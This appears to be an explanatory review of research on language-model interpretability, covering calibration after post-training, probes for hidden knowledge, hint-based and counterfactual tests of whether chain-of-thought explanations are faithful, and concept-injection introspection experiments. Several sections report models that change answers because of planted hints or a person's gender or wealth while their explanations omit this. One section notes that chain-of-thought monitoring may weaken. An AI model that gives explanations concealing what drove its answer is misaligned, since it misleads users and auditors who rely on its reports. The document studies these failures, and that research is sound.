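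Calibration varies widely among recent commercial models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% stated confidence in the easier version of the test. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. On proof problems, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.27 for Gemini 3, which had the second-best accuracy. Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst calibrated of the models tested, which included older Gemini 2.5 models.

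### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Base models tend to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this for nearly all the base models it tested, even small ones, when it grouped answers by meaning and the models answered without reasoning first.

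Post-training often worsens calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of several models on 22,267 factual queries. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each, while the post-trained models assigned a probability of at least 95% to many invented answers.

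The training objective offers one explanation. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, its favourite answer is right 70% of the time and a second answer is right the other 30%. Text prediction uses a loss that is lowest when the model gives the favourite a probability of exactly 0.7. Now suppose that training instead pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite with probability $p$, the expected reward is

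$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model learns to give its favourite every time, although it is still wrong 30% of the time. Repeated samples then agree whether or not the answer is right, so semantic entropy loses much of its value too.

Calibration depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found significant miscalibration after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It found less after training on example answers alone, which keeps the text-prediction loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks reward guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. It also cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented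 as a user's.

A model's stated confidence can partly substitute for its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites some work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of post-trained models, and other work in which it was too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

### Do activations contain more than the output shows?

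In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, an early and influential paper, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's internal state contains information about whether its answer is correct that its output doesn't reveal. They trained linear probes to predict whether answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were correct. Their main improvement was to read the activation at the token that settles the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.83 for the instruction-tuned Llama, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best logit-based score at the same tokens. On mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 for Mistral and 0.95 for Llama, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for the logit-based score.

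They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely helped when the model was usually right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some categories where the model had no preference for the correct answer. However, the probes transferred poorly to different kinds of tasks, where they rarely beat the logits.

A probe can do well on separate answers by detecting which questions are hard. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared answers to the same question. For each question, they formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and defined knowledge as

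$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Each method of scoring answers gives its own value of $K$. A model has hidden knowledge under this definition if a method based on its activations gives a higher $K$ than every method based on its output probabilities.

One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The answer's probability ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues call a perfect ranking full knowledge, but the probe gave the best candidate, "Volvo Buses", only a 0.465 chance of being correct.

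They tested each of three models on about 1,700 questions and used the best of three output-based scores as the baseline. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the baseline's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. These gaps are relative, so a 40% gap over a baseline of 0.5 would mean a $K$ of 0.7. P(True) was always the strongest baseline, which shows that the models could often recognise an answer they were unlikely to produce.

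For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since their counts imply over 200 distinct candidates per question for questions about spouses. But using the probe to choose among the model's own samples brought only a small practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

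### What newer tests found

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the supposedly hidden information is already in the logits. For their logic problems, they used the margin, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
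| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

In the smallest model, valid conclusions tended to get higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations too high. Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of problem not used to choose the cutoff. The output probabilities contained most of the information that had seemed hidden.

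The 8B model had a different problem. In 113 of its 1,200 responses, it wrote neither "YES" nor "NO".

The probe's advantage over the margin was larger on another task, where the 0.6B model had to check where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin. So the small gaps on the logic problems don't show that activations never add much, especially when a model has only partly worked something out.

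*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of text output from larger models, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can usually supply the fact when given the passage that precedes it in the article. The model "knows" the fact if it usually answers all four of the ordinary questions it is asked about the fact, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject.

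GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall directly. The definitions make the gap look larger, because a fact counts as encoded if one prompt succeeds and as not known if one question fails. Still, a better prompt may be enough to reveal some knowledge that seems to require access to activations.

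### Did the probe learn it from the labels?

A sceptic could say that the probe's ability to identify correct answers comes from its training and not from information in the model, because researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked as correct or incorrect.

The probe in *Inside-Out* can't simply have memorised the facts, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions from its training data, and a linear classifier trained on other couples can't learn whom a particular person married. But it could have learned how to combine clues. Suppose a model's activations represent how closely a name is associated with the person in the question, and also whether the name belongs to a colleague. The labels could teach the probe to subtract the second from the first, even if nothing in the model combines them to judge the answer.

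The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores used no training. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the output probabilities.

The evidence from the logic problems is clearer, because the 0.6B model's margin reached 0.887 with no training. Setting the cutoff at the median margin worked as well as fitting it to labels, and it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, so the labels can't have supplied the information.

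Part of the probe's score still came from the wording of the conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. For invalid conclusions made by swapping who did what to whom, the scores were 0.592 and 0.915, so the probe depended much more on the premises in those cases. When the researchers asked models to write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4B model (0.947 against 0.818). The models usually failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. Such visible cues are less of a concern for Gekhman and colleagues, whose candidate answers were nearly all short names.

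A real signal may also represent something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B into two kinds. Some, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, come from a strong association. Others are guesses about subjects the model has learned little about. On Llama, detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for the guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 for the errors from association. The activations seem mainly to show whether the model is recalling something about the subject.

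Guesses made up 84% of Llama's errors in that dataset, so a detector could score well overall and still miss most of the errors about famous people. The researchers sorted the errors by the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so the two kinds were bound to differ internally in some way, but this doesn't explain why associated errors look so much like correct answers.

### What each level of access allows

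With text alone, a tester can estimate how often a model gives an answer, but ten samples give only a rough figure. An answer that appears in six of them could easily have a true frequency of 40% or 80%. If an answer never appears in $n$ independent samples, its probability under that prompt is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples. The model may still have the information, because a different prompt may bring it out. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the model that had always said "YES" became 81% accurate, about the same as with the corrected cutoff. Stated confidence is also informative once someone has checked it on similar questions with known answers.

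Token probabilities show in one run how close the model came to a different answer. They can reveal a ranking that the written answers don't show, and a tester who knows roughly how many answers should be "yes" can correct the cutoff. The correction doesn't carry over reliably to new phrasings, and it can't fix every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means the margin ranked the unsupported conclusion above the supported one in nearly every pair.

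A model's activations can contain information that is missing from its output or appears there only weakly. Some of this information may be relevant to the model's claims about its own certainty. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence, so one can change while the other stays the same. To use such signals, a tester needs labelled examples similar to the cases being tested. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) recommends rechecking probes against behaviour after every model update.

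A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. On ant paths of four to six moves, the probe on the 0.6B model scored only 0.581 and the margin scored 0.538. The model may never have computed the position, or it may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

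## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

People who can't examine a model's activations can still ask it to explain itself, and many models write out their reasoning without being asked. These accounts come in several forms:

- **Reasoning before the answer.** In a chain of thought, the model writes steps first and the answer last, so the steps may help to produce the answer.
- **A reason given afterwards.** The answer is already on the page, so the reason can describe what produced it but can't have contributed.
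- **A report about an internal state.** For example, a model might write that it is "thinking about" the sea while it copies out an unrelated sentence.

(Stated confidence is a report of the last sort.)

### How reasoning can omit what decided the answer

A chain of thought affects the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically works out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. When it adds the sides, it can read the 13 from its own text instead of computing it again.

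Now suppose the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may write the same steps, put 32 in the last one and never mention the hint. The final answer still depends on the written steps, since the model copies it from the last line. But a reader would mistake the 32 for an addition error, though it came from the hint. A hint can also bypass the written steps, because the model can attend directly to the prompt when it produces the answer.

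In a LessWrong post, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which is faithfulness in the usual sense, from causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation helped produce the answer. The triangle reasoning has only causal faithfulness. A reason given after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of explanatory faithfulness in 2023. It has four steps:

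1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours another option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the favoured option.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the cue.

If the model switches its answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the cue on 10 of them, its acknowledgement rate is 25%. Some switches may be due to chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to acknowledge.

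As one of their cues, Turpin and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position in every worked example at the start of the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. Across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate that reasoning is faithful. When reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs)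 led models to exploit hints more, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. It was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% for what Young calls consistency hints.

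These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on a judgement about what counts as an acknowledgement. For example, if a model writes "The note says B, but I'll check" and then chooses B, it is unclear whether it has acknowledged the hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance.

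Results also depend on which text the tester checks. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the response. A simpler possibility is that final responses are shorter and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final response will usually not learn of the hint.

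### Do the hints still work?

The test only works if the cue changes the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues write in their post that cues mostly don't change recent models' answers, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the cues reliably. If a model never switches its answer, it has no influence from the cue to acknowledge, so the test can't show whether its explanations are faithful in other situations.

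*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam. The positional pattern had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose the favoured position only 1% to 2% of the time. But when a question included an incorrect hint such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of these tests, and the other two almost never did.

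So newer models ignore some cues and follow others. A plain statement of the correct answer resembles an instruction from the user, and developers train models to follow instructions. That makes the switching less surprising, but it doesn't excuse an explanation that presents the hinted answer as a medical conclusion. The detector searched for fixed word patterns, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint. It also checked only the explanations that the models returned, and Young's results suggest that any separate reasoning text might have mentioned the hint more often.

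### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, which hint tests don't show. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), they changed the reasoning and let the model answer from the changed version. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their tests, which would work as follows on the triangle problem.

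| Change to the reasoning | Example | If the answer stays at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Stop before the third side is worked out | The model didn't need the missing steps |
| Add a mistake | Write that the third side is 14 cm | The model ignored the step or corrected it |
| Paraphrase it | Keep the steps and change the wording | The answer didn't depend on the exact wording |
| Replace it with filler | Put meaningless tokens in place of the steps | The content of the steps wasn't necessary |

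If the model relies on the steps, adding the mistake should change its answer to 5 + 12 + 14 = 31.

Lanham and colleagues found that models' dependence on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks. Smaller models often depended on it more than larger ones, and dependence was lower for easier addition problems. This makes sense if a capable model can solve an easy problem without writing out the steps. It would then write them because users expect them.

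Models also make their own mistakes and correct them without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model wrote that a triangle's third side was 16, then used the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides. Some computation outside the written steps must have supplied the 13. Similarly, if a model's answer doesn't change after a mistake is planted in its reasoning, the model may have read the step carefully and corrected it, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning has no effect.

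In a related test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced the quoted text for one step at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the answer often didn't depend on the stated steps.

That conclusion is too strong. The redacted text seems to be the passage of the question that a step quotes, so the test measures whether the model needed that passage. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test, like others that delete one passage at a time, can also miss evidence the model used if something else in the prompt duplicates it. For example, one question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white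 blood cells. Removing the mention of silver hair might not change a diagnosis that the blood cells also support.

The study also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but the two rates have very different bases. ChatGPT initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that removing steps spoiled a right answer about 5% of the time and corrected a wrong one about a third of the time. Because there were so few wrong answers to correct, overall accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

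### Editing concepts in the question

A better way to find out what influenced an answer is to change one fact in the question and leave the rest alone. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

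Matton and colleagues turn this into a score. The causal effect of a concept $C$, such as gender, is how much the model's answers change when someone edits it:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value $c$ changed to $c'$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the model answers both versions with the same probabilities, and grows as they differ. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of the model's explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two:

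$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \text{EE}(x, \cdot)\big).$$

It is high when the concepts that change the answer most are also the ones that the explanations mention most.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o.

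| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The men's wealth mattered most, but the explanations never cited it. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly mattered. The plain correlation of these numbers is −0.50. Three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions, which gives −0.34 with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

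GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the question no longer mentioned the men's wealth, the model frequently chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that this influence is not revealed in their explanations.

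Across 30 questions about social bias, the average score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the scores were lower: 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The scores also depend on another language model editing the questions cleanly, and the method can give wrong results when concepts are correlated.

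### Contradicting the explanation

Some explanations contain facts that aren't in the question, so there is nothing in the question to edit. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test these by adding the opposite of the explanation to the prompt. If $E$ is the explanation and $\neg E$ its opposite, the score is

$$S = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for its original answer to the question $X$.

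*FaithLM* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a model that answers "No" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model explains that similar poles push each other away. When the researchers add the opposite statement, that similar poles pull each other closer, the answer becomes "Yes". The explanation's score is the drop in the probability of the original answer, so if the probability of "No" fell from 0.95 to 0.10, the score would be 0.85. The method then repeatedly rewrites the explanation to raise this score. Chuang and colleagues report that the rewritten explanations are also closer to those written by people.

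However, a contradiction can change an answer whether or not the model used the original explanation. A model that had memorised "No" as the answer to this question could still switch to "Yes" if a sentence in the prompt contradicted the explanation, just as false hints changed answers in the medical study. Conversely, a model that resists false statements would get a low score even if its explanation were accurate. The test therefore shows that the explanation is relevant to the answer, but not that the model relied on it. Comparing the explanation with human ones doesn't help much either, because similarity to them measures plausibility.

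### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on results like these to argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where a false explanation could do more damage.

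Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be sound, causally relevant and complete, meaning that it includes everything relevant to the conclusion. Soundness seems out of place on this list. If a model chose a candidate because of her gender and its chain of thought included this reason, the explanation would be accurate even though the reasoning was bad. The objection about completeness is stronger, because nearly all the failures above are omissions. Barez and colleagues still support using chains of thought, but recommend checking them against other evidence, such as activation patching or edited questions, before relying on them.

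### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation is for. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient. They test this as follows:

1. A model answers a question about, say, a patient, and explains its answer.
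2. The researchers find a similar patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts what the original model will answer for the similar patient.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The original model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

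$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347.$$

The explanations removed about a third of the errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

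Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. All the models' scores were positive, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Beyond a modest size, bigger models' explanations of themselves were not clearly better. Hong and Roth ran a similar test with human users as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

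The size of the gain depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a better predictor, from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that a small change in the patient would change the answer. Explanations roughly halved these errors in the three open-weight predictors.

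Any sensible explanation might do that, regardless of which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
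| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and each difference was statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other family's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't require privileged knowledge. It may come from what capable models have in common, such as a tendency to treat chest pain as evidence of heart disease. The remaining advantage needn't come from examining internal states, because a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training, as Mayne and colleagues note in their post.

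Some explanations misled the predictors, and 7.7% of GPT-5.2's led all five to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. One Gemma model had an NSG of −30.4% on the dilemmas.

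### Why both findings can hold

An explanation can be informative on average and still omit something important. Suppose an observer predicts a model's diagnoses for 100 similar patients and gets 70 right without the explanation and 80 with it, which is an NSG of one third. Suppose also that 5 of these patients differ from the original patient only in sex, and the model changes its diagnosis for all 5, but the explanation never mentions sex. The observer gets those 5 wrong, even though the explanation improves predictions for the other patients. A test that changed only the patient's sex would find, in every case, an influence that the explanation omitted.

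Hint tests are selective in this way. They plant a cue that a good explanation of the subject wouldn't normally mention, and count only the cases in which the cue changed the answer. Mayne and colleagues' patients come from ordinary medical data, where the features that affect the answer are mostly ones doctors talk about. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide anything, and the researchers leave open how accurate the explanations would be if the models had one.

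Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. It doesn't need written reasoning for a multiple-choice question it could answer at once, so any reasoning it does write may not be faithful. Mayne and colleagues expect the need for written reasoning to become a weaker safeguard as models become able to do more of the work without writing it out.

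How much to trust a model's account of its reasoning depends on the purpose. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even if it isn't strictly faithful. For example, it can help someone scanning thousands of transcripts for misconduct if it often reveals it. But an explanation that doesn't mention gender isn't enough to certify that gender played no part in a hiring decision. An auditor would do better to change the gender and run the model again.

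### Can a model detect a change to its own activations?

Reports about internal states are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what the true state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets round this by creating the state himself. His method, concept injection, is a use of steering:

1. Record the model's activation $h_w$ after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word $w$, such as "dust".
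2. Subtract the average activation for other words, which leaves a vector that represents the concept.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model responds.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model reported an injection and named the right concept before otherwise mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that had already written several sentences about dust could infer the injection from its own text.

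Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones tended to take over its response. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

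Lindsey ran several controls. To check whether the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, he injected them during unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no", and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey also tested whether the model reported detecting a thought because this let it write the injected word. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

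The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the concept. He also warns that successful reports contain details that nobody can verify. A model may correctly report "dust" and add that the thought feels artificial, but only the detection and the name have support from the experiment. (Researchers can also train a second model to describe activations.)

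In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier response, and the model later called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its after-the-fact account therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. But the account was also easy to make false, since the model claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had inserted.

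Other groups have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists a replication by Vogel on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others by Lederman and Mahowald. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models for the task and reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, with no false positives. Training can evidently teach a model to report such changes, but this does not show that its ordinary reports are accurate.

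*Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models could detect an injected concept without reporting it. In Qwen-32B and two other models, the logits responded to injected concepts even though by default the models denied the injection in their written answers. The signal faded in the final layers.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Latent Introspection* cites experiments in which models that passed the detection test couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. They may only be detecting that something is unusual. Naming the right concept may not require more than that, because the injected vector itself makes the concept's name more likely, which could be enough to produce the word once a model has reported an anomaly.

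## Can activations be translated into plain language?

A model's reports about its own activations are unreliable, so researchers have also built separate translators. Some are fixed calculations that produce a list of words. Others are activation verbalisers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. The output is easier to read than a probe's score or an attribution graph, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which property to look for. But a translator that writes fluent English can also include details that have no basis in the activations.

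### The logit lens

Every language model already contains one translator from activations to words, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ that it applies after the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to a middle layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies at the end. A researcher could apply the lens to the film review and look for the layer at which "negative" overtakes "positive".

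The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last, so it works only if both layers represent a word in the same way. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the unembedding matrix computes the score for "negative" from the second. If a middle layer represents the answer "negative" as (1, 0) and later layers turn it into (0, 1), the logit lens gives "negative" a score of 0 at the middle layer, even though the model has already computed the answer.

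### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for what the later layers do. The correction uses a Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how much each number in the final layer's activation changes when each number at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts:

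$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le u}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{(u)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(s)}},$$

where $L$ is the last layer, $s$ is the position of the activation and $u$ is the same position or a later one. The lens then multiplies an activation by the average table before the usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

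In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so "negative" gets the score it should.

The average matters because a single prompt may use a concept in an unusual way. If a prompt says "If the review is negative, write 7", the direction for a negative opinion raises the score of "7". Averaged over 1,000 varied prompts, this effect nearly vanishes, leaving a general tendency to produce words like "negative" or "bad". The lens therefore lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, now or later. It doesn't show how the model is using the concept in a particular prompt.

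In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model only counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and words related to introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The readout was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and it switched to the next token in the last few layers. "Halfway" looks like a record of progress through the count, but that is the reader's interpretation, because the lens shows only the word.

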